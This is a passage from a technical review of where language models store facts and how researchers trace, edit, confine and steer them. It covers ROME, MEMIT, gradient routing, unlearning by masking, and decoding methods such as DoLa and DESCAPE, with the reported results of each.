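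Ravfogel and colleagues also trained linear probes on five pretrained language models to predict a subject's attributes from the vector at its last token. The probes worked best 50 to 80% of the way through the network. When the subject was a person, the average reciprocal rank of the right answer, where 1 is perfect, was 0.44 at the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. This fits the idea that enrichment gradually builds up, over several layers, the information that the small models store in a table, but the evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

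Questions that chain several facts provide a possible reason for spreading facts over depth. To find the currency of the country where the Colosseum stands, a model needs one fact to look up the next. Ravfogel and colleagues describe two ways to do this within a single run, using one layer per step:

- The subject's vector contains the answers to every possible chain, and each layer discards those that don't fit the next relation. With ten relations and three steps, 1,000 candidates would shrink to 100, then 10, then one. This is narrowing by elimination, but the dimension needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.
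- Embeddings stay small, and each layer has an MLP large enough to look up any fact. The same fact then has to be available in several layers, because a question may need it at any step.

The second method would make redundancy useful. But the models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained themselves all had one layer, so their experiments don't show whether deep models learn either method. A one-layer model handled four-step chains almost perfectly when it could write out each intermediate answer.

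### How recall develops during training

Nichani and colleagues also worked out the order in which a simplified model learns. When there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns which answers go with each relation and ignores the subject. At that stage it would answer the Colosseum question with a random country. In a test with four relations and eight answers for each, the loss started near $\ln 32 \approx 3.5$, levelled off near $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$, and then fell towards zero. The model probably learns relations first because each one appears in far more training examples than each subject does.

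In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used 160 facts to study OLMo-7B at 40 training snapshots and in its final version. For each predicted token, they traced contributions backwards from the output and kept those above a threshold. They classified the model's components by how widely they contributed. General components were active across whole sentences, while others contributed mainly to the answers for one relation or to a single answer.

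| Attention heads, out of 1,024 | First snapshot | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to a relation's answers | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to a single answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, including those specific to entities | 113 | 423 |

The number of heads involved almost quadrupled. Most new answer-specific heads had previously been inactive rather than general, and general heads kept their role from one snapshot to the next 95% of the time. Answer-specific heads did so only 48% of the time, which suggests that the heads that help with a particular fact keep changing. Some of this turnover may come from heads that hover around the threshold.

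Of the heads that were answer-specific in the final model or the last snapshot before it, only about a fifth were answer-specific in both. Hakimi and colleagues treat this as a sign of high turnover, but the snapshot had been trained on 838 billion tokens and the final model on 2.7 trillion, so the heads had a long time to change.

MLPs seemed to change roles less than attention heads did. Most kept a general role, although several became specific to a relation's answers at about the time accuracy passed 80%. The comparison is uneven because each MLP contains thousands of neurons, and a group that large will be active for almost any token even if its individual neurons specialise.

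The model reached 80% accuracy on location facts after about 104 billion tokens, but took about 293 billion to do so on facts whose answers were people's names. By then, the right name was usually among its top ten candidates, even when it wasn't first. This suggests that in the later part of learning these facts, the model was mostly learning to rank plausible names.

### Where fine-tuning writes new facts

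Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on new text, lets researchers control exactly which facts a model learns. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented countries, capitals and the animals that the capitals were famous for. One set of texts stated each fact directly. The other linked the two names through a temporary clue, for instance by colouring several cities and then saying that the country's capital is the green one. Llama 3 8B learned both sets well enough to answer direct questions, but it could use the facts in other ways only after the indirect texts:

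| Test | After direct statements | After indirect texts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Question in reverse | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Two-step question | 38.8% | 92.5% |

After training on direct statements, the model gave the capital's name almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is". It had learned that the names occur together without learning the relation between them.

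Zhang and colleagues then undid the changes to the weights, layer by layer. In models trained on direct statements, simple answers depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, whereas multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third of the network. In models trained on indirect texts, both depended on the lowest third. They conclude that models store co-occurrence in the middle layers and true factual associations in the lower layers. A related explanation is that a fact available in an early layer leaves the model more layers in which to combine it with another fact or match it to an option.

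But storing facts in early layers isn't enough. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only the lowest ten layers to change, training on direct statements still gave poor results, with 51.2% on multiple choice. The co-occurrences apparently moved into those layers. Resetting the upper layers after training and then training again worked better, at 71.3%, but still far less well than changing the form of the training text.

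In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) asked where in the prompt a model uses the weights that changed when it learned a fact. They fine-tuned four small models on invented film facts. They then ran the original model on prompts such as "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with", but used the fine-tuned weights at selected tokens. Unlike activation patching, this method doesn't overwrite what earlier layers have computed.

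Using the fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them at every other token recovered almost none. Fine-tuning had therefore changed both enrichment at the name and recall at the end of the prompt. In Gemma and Llama 3, much of the recall came from MLPs and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the network.

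Nief and colleagues report that either enrichment or recall alone is sometimes enough to produce the right answer. The results vary by model, so they don't establish that a single model stores two complete copies of a fact. Without the new weights at the last token, enrichment had to work alone, and accuracy was near zero in every model except GPT-2 XL. Recall alone was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. An answer counted as correct if it was among the top five tokens. The experiment is good evidence that training writes a fact in more than one place, but weaker evidence that each place is enough by itself.

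### Keeping knowledge in a chosen place

The residual stream is another reason for facts to spread. Every component's output is added to the final vector, so apart from effects that pass through later layers, the gradient at the last token pushes the outputs of all heads and MLPs in the same direction. Any component whose input distinguishes the Colosseum from other subjects can learn part of the answer, and these components all learn at once until the error is small. None of these studies measures how much of the spread this causes, but if it matters, blocking the gradient in most of the network should confine knowledge to the rest.

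Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with a mask $m$ that depends on the training data:

$$x = m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \text{stop}(a)$$

Here $a$ is a layer's output, and "stop" leaves a value unchanged but prevents gradients from passing through it. The model's output is the same as before, but the model learns only through the parts where $m$ is 1.

Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in a 20-layer model. The output tokens most aligned with that dimension then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once a region has learned something useful about a topic, it also reduces the error on related text, so other regions have less left to learn. The same effect was harmful in the experiments with invented capitals, where learning co-occurrences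 reduced the error so much that the model stopped learning anything more useful.

Absorption helps when labels are incomplete. In a small model trained on children's stories, when some forest stories were unlabelled, routing removed knowledge of forests more effectively than training without the labelled ones. Routing also harmed performance on other stories, and the harm grew as more of the data was routed. A rival design, which gave forest stories a separate MLP that other stories never used, failed unless every forest story was labelled.

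Confinement was imperfect in a test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons had clearly been used for much besides virology. After a little further training on ordinary text and two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology texts and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. These increases correspond to falls of about 17% and 3% in the typical probability of the right token.

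Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for one topic, and treat training texts in three ways:

| Text | Parts the model uses | Parts that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as on the topic | All | Reserved parts only |
| Labelled as off the topic | All except the reserved parts | All except the reserved parts |
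| Unlabelled | All | All |

Because the model is trained to work without the reserved parts, deleting them later should do less damage. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved parts of it for biology. After they deleted those parts, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, at any given level of general performance. The method made training on general knowledge 6% slower.

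They also measured how much biology text the model needed to regain normal performance on the topic. It needed 92 million tokens, as did a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model whose biology knowledge was suppressed after training needed only 13 million. By this measure, deleting the reserved parts left about as little biology knowledge as strict filtering did. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less knowledge from unlabelled text leaked into the other parts as the models grew. This trend may not continue in models a thousand times larger.

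*Beyond Data Filtering* confines a topic to a known part of the network, but that part runs through every layer. So biology facts may still be spread across layers, and the method doesn't identify which of the reserved neurons store a particular fact.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. Training on hazardous texts updates only a chosen group of experts, and training on general texts updates only the other, original experts. The router can't select the chosen group during general texts, so the original experts must work without it and should gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they hold. Attention, embeddings and the experts that all tokens share stay frozen, so any hazardous facts already in those parts would remain. This could matter a lot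 if facts are as widely shared between attention and MLPs as the theory allows.

A lookup table would be a more precise place to keep a single fact. Ravfogel and colleagues note that tables need less computation than large MLPs, and that this has motivated new architectures with embeddings at each layer. In their own one-layer models, they could usually change a subject's answer for one relation, without affecting its other answers, by changing that subject's vector. But each of their subjects was a single token with its own row in the table. A name such as "Colosseum" may take several tokens, none of which belongs to it alone, so some layer has to combine them before the model can look anything up.

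## Editing and steering facts as a test of control

To make an ordinary language model place the Colosseum in Spain, researchers have to change weights that also serve other facts, or change the model's vectors while it runs. How well these interventions work is the most direct evidence on whether factual information is hard to control precisely.

### Four tests of precise control

Suppose someone edits a model so that the Colosseum is in Spain. Precise control requires the edit to pass four tests:

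- *The target changes.* "The Colosseum is in the country of" now continues with "Spain".
- *Rewordings follow.* The model also answers "Spain" when the question takes another form.
- *Unrelated facts stay.* The Leaning Tower of Pisa is still in Italy, and the Colosseum is as old as before.
- *Consequences follow.* The capital of the country where the Colosseum stands is now Madrid.

CounterFact covers the first two tests and part of the third. Its neighbouring prompts test other subjects in Italy, but not the Colosseum's other attributes. The usual scoring is also lenient, since an edit counts as successful if "Spain" becomes more probable than "Italy", even when a third word is more probable than both.

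Testing an edit by its consequences needs care because a false fact doesn't have one clear set of consequences. If the Colosseum is in Spain, either it is no longer in Rome or Rome is now in Spain, and the edit doesn't specify which. Asking for the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands is a fair test because the answer is Madrid in both cases.

### How ROME rewrites one matrix

Meng and colleagues published ROME (rank-one model editing) together with causal tracing. ROME changes a single matrix $W$, the second one in the MLP of a chosen layer, which they treat as a linear associative memory. The columns of a matrix $K$ are the keys already stored in $W$, and the columns of $V$ are their values. If training has fitted $W$ by least squares, then $WKK^T = VK^T$.

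The edit adds a pair, $k_*$ for the Colosseum and $v_*$ for its new location, while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\|\hat W K - V\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Write $C = KK^T$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ for the constraint, the derivative is zero when

$$\hat W C = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T = WC + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the new matrix, and the constraint then fixes $\Lambda$:

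$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T,\qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^T C^{-1}k_*}$$

The change is one column vector times one row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by

$$(\hat W - W)k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1}k}{k_*^T C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction measures the side effect. In the earlier example, the keys were (1, 0, 0) for the Colosseum, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for the Louvre. Without the correction by $C^{-1}$, the Eiffel Tower's output would receive 60% of the Colosseum's change. With the correction, the fraction is zero, because three independent keys fit in three dimensions. Once there are more keys than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Nobody has the full list of a real model's keys, so ROME estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text.

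The key $k_*$ is the matrix's average input at the last token of "Colosseum" over a sample of short random prefixes. Finding $v_*$ takes a search by gradient descent. ROME looks for an MLP output $z$ at that token that makes the model answer "Spain", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Colosseum is a":

$$v_* = \arg\min_z\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_j -\log P_z[\text{Spain}\mid x_j + p]\ +\ D_{KL}\left(P_z[\cdot\mid p']\,\|\,P[\cdot\mid p']\right)$$

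Here $x_j$ is a random prefix, $p$ is the prompt about the country and $p'$ is "The Colosseum is a". No step in this procedure locates where the model stores "Italy".

### Spreading the change over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, drops the strict constraint and minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats this as the main difference between the two methods. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ are the errors that the old weights make on them, the update is

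$$\Delta = RK_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ represents the old keys, with a weight that controls how strongly the edit protects them. For a single new fact with key $k$, the output moves only $q/(1+q)$ of the intended distance, where $q = k^TC_0^{-1}k$. ROME reaches its target vector exactly, while a MEMIT update in one layer stops short.

MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector $z_i$ that the subject's last token should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then edits layer 3, aiming to close one sixth of the gap between the current vector and $z_i$. It recomputes the vectors and edits layer 4 to close one fifth of the remaining gap, and continues this way until layer 8, where it aims to close all of what remains. This design follows the view that recall is distributed across layers, since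 each layer contributes a similar share of the new fact.

The table gives CounterFact scores for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. The scores for single edits come from a later replication in *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from the MEMIT paper.

| Edits | New answer beats old | Same, reworded | Neighbouring subjects keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
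| None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, each edit tested alone | 99.9% | 99.0% | 79.4% |
| ROME, 10,000 edits in succession | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME's scores for single edits are strong evidence that local changes to a network can control facts. Changing one matrix in one of 28 layers changes the answer, even when the prompt is reworded, and does little harm to answers about neighbouring subjects. This suggests that distributed storage doesn't make every fact uncontrollable. MEMIT's result is also impressive, though its side effects are larger, with a net of about one in ten neighbouring comparisons switching to the wrong answer. Some relations were also harder to edit than others, and every editing method in the comparison had trouble changing the sport that an athlete plays.

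More recent work supports a different form of local control. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits weight matrices into learned components and deletes those with the greatest influence on a chosen feature. This affects the chosen feature more selectively than deleting the same number of random components. However, random deletion is a weak baseline, and the experiment targets features rather than facts.

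The ScatterAI newsletter item *Factual Associations in LLMs Are Stored as Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) reports that small subspaces of middle-layer MLP weights hold most factual recall, and that editing them retains 94% of unrelated information. The item names no paper, authors or model, so it is weak evidence. Even if the figure is right, losing 6% of unrelated information would be a lot of damage for an edit. ROME had already shown that a rank-one change can redirect a fact, but that doesn't establish that the original fact occupied the same subspace.

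### The best layer to edit

If edits work because they reach the place where a fact is stored, they should work best at the layer where causal tracing locates that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited the fact at that layer with ROME and recorded the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

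$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so edits at the other layers left little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the contrast between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, where success varied more. There the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.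 It added the most when the edit had to restore the right answer on the same noisy input that tracing uses. They also found no relationship in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, or with scores based on rewordings and neighbours.

To explain how an edit can succeed in a layer where the fact apparently isn't stored, Hase and colleagues propose that a single edit overrides what five or ten other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also raise the objection that later layers depend on receiving the right input, so where new information enters should matter. Lad and colleagues later found that swapping neighbouring middle layers does little harm, which weakens the objection, but only for layers close together.

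The bottleneck explanation from Hochman and colleagues fits the same data. If recall has to pass through the subject's last token, writing "Spain" there will work at many depths, regardless of where "Italy" came from. The two explanations are compatible, and ROME's search for $v_*$ favours both. The search tries vectors until the rest of the network outputs "Spain", so it can find one strong enough to outweigh the old answer without removing it.

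A third possibility is that tracing is too noisy to locate single facts but still reveals a stage that facts generally go through. This would reconcile the results of Hase and colleagues with those of Meng and colleagues, who averaged over many facts and found that edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best near the layers that tracing had identified. However, Hase and colleagues obtained nearly identical results when they kept only facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, although those facts should have been the easiest to locate.

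### Edits that follow the subject whatever the relation

CounterFact's neighbouring prompts can't reveal damage to other facts about the edited subject. Liu and colleagues added prompts about the subject's other relations and checked whether the model still ranked the original answer above the newly inserted one. In their example, ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, and the edited model then gives British answers about his wife and other unrelated matters.

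Edits often disrupt answers to unrelated questions. After editing, the original answer to an unrelated question remained more probable than the inserted one in only 41.1% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 48.5% in GPT-J and 53.6% in Llama 2 7B. The figure was 100% for the unedited models because the researchers built the test from those models' own top predictions. In a failed case, an edited model might rate "Spain" as more probable than the year it originally gave for the Colosseum's completion.

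Liu and colleagues argue that ROME causes unintended changes because it edits at the subject's last token, before the model has processed the relation, so the edit applies whatever is asked about the subject. Their alternative, RETS, edits a later layer at the relation's last token and adds a constraint to avoid changing facts about other subjects.

| Model and method | Reworded questions | Neighbouring subjects | Same subject, other relations |
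|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, RETS | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

RETS protects the subject's other attributes but generalises less well to new wordings. Without the extra constraint, its score for neighbouring subjects in GPT-2 XL falls to 35.1%. An edit at the subject tends to affect everything about that subject, while an edit at the relation tends to affect every subject that has that relation. This fits the finding that the last relation token accumulates attributes typical of the relation, such as country names, through most of the network's layers.

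But the position can't be the whole explanation. In an unedited model, the vector at "Colosseum" is also the same for every question, yet it supports different answers about the country and the year. An edit there could in principle change one answer without changing the other. The linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues built suggest how, since each relation has its own map from the subject's vector to an answer. A better $v_*$ would change the output of the map for countries and little else. ROME's objective does little to encourage this, because its only safeguard for the subject is the prompt "The Colosseum is a". Adding prompts about the building's age, style and purpose to the search for $v_*$ would test whether the objective is the cause.

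### Consequences and reversals

Ripple effects are the effects that an edit should have on related facts. For example, if an edit changes a subject's country, the model's answer about the country's capital should change too, but a method that writes one association at the subject doesn't guarantee this.

In one ROME example, an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The model then gave Curie a medical career but made up the details, describing him as the inventor of the first vaccine and a collaborator of the surgeon Joseph Lister. The edit did not control these details, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models tend to generate plausible new facts without any basis.

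Reversals fail for a simpler reason. In MEMIT, "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, because the first uses a key for Tim Cook and the second a key for Apple. One fact is therefore distributed across two associations, stored under two subjects, in a way that layer-by-layer experiments can't detect. The problem also occurs with fine-tuning. After Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on direct statements of invented facts, the model had difficulty reversing those facts or combining them with others. Much of the difficulty with a fact's consequences may therefore come from what a model learns from a plain statement, rather than from where an edit stores the fact.

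### Many edits in succession

A model that needs regular corrections will accumulate edits, and ROME performs poorly after many of them. In the MEMIT paper's comparison, it performed well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. By 10,000 edits, its scores were about the same as guessing between the old and new answers.

The ROME formula suggests a reason. ROME protects old keys through $C$, which it computes once from Wikipedia text, so facts inserted by earlier edits get no special protection. Each edit also shifts the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one, and these small shifts add up over thousands of edits.

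Unlike ROME, MEMIT solves for all the new facts together and spreads them over six layers. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) helps to separate the effects of these two differences by applying MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, on a sample of 2,000. The score for neighbouring subjects then fell steadily as the edits accumulated, so using several layers doesn't prevent the damage by itself. However, ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did. Solving for the facts together probably explains much of MEMIT's success with 10,000 facts, but it requires knowing all the edits in advance.

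### Steering during a run

Side effects on other stored knowledge are one reason to leave the weights alone and intervene during a run instead. Rana's moves between answer centroids worked this way. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, used the approach to supply a missing step in a chain of facts. GPT-2 could say where the Great Barrier Reef is, but did worse when the prompt called it "the largest coral reef system in the world". The researchers added the missing name to the output of one attention layer:

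$$a_l \leftarrow a_l + \tau\,B\,(W^{out})^T$$

Here $B$ marks the tokens of "The Great Barrier Reef", so the added vector is the sum of those tokens' output vectors, and $\tau$ sets its strength. In GPT-2 Small, an injection at layer 9 raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%. With the best combination of layer and strength, gains reached 424%.

These gains are relative, and some started from very low probabilities. On the larger of the two datasets, the right answer had an average probability of about 0.2% or less, so a 424% increase would leave it near 1%. Injecting common words at random usually lowered the probability of the right answer, which shows that the content of the injection matters. This comparison somewhat favours the chosen names because it used the settings that had worked best for them. However, Sakarvadia and colleagues also injected words from different parts of speech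 at other layers and strengths. The method also requires someone to know already which fact is missing.

Other methods try to make answers more factual without specifying any fact. DoLa, from 2024, compares the next-token scores at an earlier layer with those at the last layer and favours tokens whose scores have risen. This resembles narrowing. If common words appear early and facts late, the difference between layers should bring out the facts. DoLa should do less well when the right answer already scores high at the earlier layer.

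Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared DoLa with a method of their own, DESCAPE. They first set the outputs of several consecutive MLPs to zero and measured how much the log probability of the right answer fell. The drop was largest for layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and for layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B, although the effect in Qwen was more diffuse. For any candidate token $v$, the signal is

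$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{without span}}(v)$$

The signal was high for names and numbers and near zero for function words. Unusually high values were more common for false tokens than for true ones, so the same MLPs that help a model state facts also push it towards errors. DESCAPE gives a bonus to tokens with a moderate signal and penalises tokens with a signal above 3, which means the MLPs have made the token at least 20 times as probable. A small trained probe estimates the signal to avoid running the model twice.

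The next table gives TruthfulQA scores that combine whether answers were true and informative. Beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences at once, is the fairest baseline because DESCAPE builds on it.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Beam search | DoLa | DESCAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 44.9 | 39.3 | 48.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.6 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7 | 41.5 | 34.3 | 42.2 |

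DoLa lowered the score in two of the three models. DESCAPE beat beam search by 3.6 points in Llama and by less than one point in the other two. On Natural Questions, which has short answers, Llama's exact-match rate fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. Ryu and colleagues attribute at least some such losses to longer answers, and adding an instruction to give only the answer raised exact matches by 13 points.

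DESCAPE did slightly worse with the true signal than with the probe's estimate in all three models. If the gains came from measuring the MLPs' contribution accurately, the true signal should have done at least as well. The probe may be picking up something else that helps, or the differences may be noise. These methods change the general tendency of a model's answers but can't edit an individual fact, such as the Colosseum's location.

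### A deadline for written facts

The depth at which a fact enters the network matters a great deal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* while passing facts from one model to another. For each object, the receiving model's prompt has slots filled with the neutral word "unknown". To record that candy A is red, the researchers add a direction for "red" to the vector at one of A's slots. They calculate this direction in advance by averaging the difference between the model's vectors for "red" and "unknown" over twelve contexts.

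They write the colours and tastes of two candies and ask about one colour and one taste, then swap one attribute between the candies and ask both questions again. The model passes only if all four answers are right, so it has to use the changed fact and keep the unchanged one. The table shows results for nine models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, with a single write at each depth.

| Depth of the write, as a share of the network | Range of success | Models above 50% |
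|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89.6–100% | 9 of 9 |
| 0.35 | 7.3–100% | 3 of 9 |
| 0.5 | 0–85.4% | 1 of 9 |
| 0.65 | 0–11.5% | 0 of 9 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0 of 9 |

In tests on four other models, writes at depths of 0.65 and 0.8 still failed when made stronger. To find out why, Li and colleagues wrote the fact early but hid it from attention in the lower layers, by restoring what attention would have read from the neutral slots. Hiding it in the lower half of the network reduced success to 2.1% or less in two models and from 100% to 59.4% in a third. Hiding it up to a depth of 0.65 reduced success to 6.2% or less in all four. Later tokens evidently receive the fact through attention in the lower layers, so a write made after those layers comes too late.

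Processing at the slot matters as well. In GLM-4-9B, writing the fact at a depth of 0.35 gave 8.3% success. Writing it at 0.2 and hiding it from attention below 0.35 gave 72.9%, although attention could first read the fact at about the same depth in both cases. The layers between 0.2 and 0.35 must have put the early write into a more usable form.

These facts were arbitrary and came from outside, so the receiving model had not stored them anywhere. Writing a fact at a given depth can therefore work even if the model never stored it there, which supports the bottleneck explanation of Hase and colleagues' results. ROME's default layer in GPT-J is 21% of the way through the network, and MEMIT's layers run from 11 to 29%. Those layers may be good places to edit because a fact written there is present early enough for later layers to use it.

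ROME's late edits seem to contradict this deadline, since they had high rewrite scores almost to the last layer. This is probably because ROME searches for a vector that forces one answer to one particular prompt, and can use any attention that still reads from the subject in the upper layers. Li and colleagues used fixed directions that had to work for questions that weren't known in advance. A late edit can therefore pass the first test of control more easily than the others.

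A harder task comes close to testing consequences. The researchers wrote a vector into the model encoding that a person was at a landmark, such as Meteora, then asked who was in Greece. To answer, the model had to combine the written fact with one from its own weights. Four models succeeded in 23.9 to 64.0% of cases, compared with 87.1 to 97.2% when they received the same information as text. Landmark names take several tokens, which may account for some of the gap. A written vector can trigger further recall, but less reliably than a sentence in the prompt.

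### Storage, objective and timing as causes of failure

Several of these editing failures have explanations other than the obvious one, distributed storage. The spread of "Spain" to the Colosseum's other attributes seems to come mainly from a weakness in ROME's objective. Edits to late layers fail because they take effect too late in the forward pass. Storing each fact in a single layer would solve neither problem.

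ROME changes only one matrix and still affects neighbouring subjects, so interference between subjects comes from distributed storage within a matrix, not across layers. A better objective can reduce this interference but not remove it. Training methods that reserve parts of a network for a topic, such as gradient routing, wouldn't remove it either, because facts within the topic would still share weights.

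The spread across layers should matter most for erasing a fact. One strong write at a bottleneck is enough to override "Italy", but to erase it, an editor has to find every component that can supply it, and the alternative paths suggest there may be several. To test whether ROME erases a fact or only overrides it, researchers could edit the Colosseum's country, then skip the edited MLP at the subject's last token. If "Italy" comes back, the edit only overrode the old fact, and other layers still hold it. "Italy" will probably return, since models usually tolerate the loss of a single middle layer.

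### Working without a complete account

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to work out a model's mechanisms in full, though doing so before trying to control them would be one response to these difficulties. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of detail. Lindsey's examples of current needs include monitoring reasoning that models don't write down and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google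 DeepMind. These decisions concern priorities and don't show that a complete account is impossible.

Partial measurements don't reliably lead to working edits, at least for skills more complex than recalling a fact. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports five attempts to improve a model's spatial reasoning by directly changing at most 0.1% of its weights, without training. In one attempt, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra access to the model's weights and activations, and it proposed changes to four MLP matrices. In another, they wrote eight neurons by hand in the key-value form of an MLP memory. These neurons raised accuracy on one intermediate step from 26.7% to 65.3% on new examples, just below the 70% the researchers had required in advance. None of the five attempts improved on the patched model they started from.
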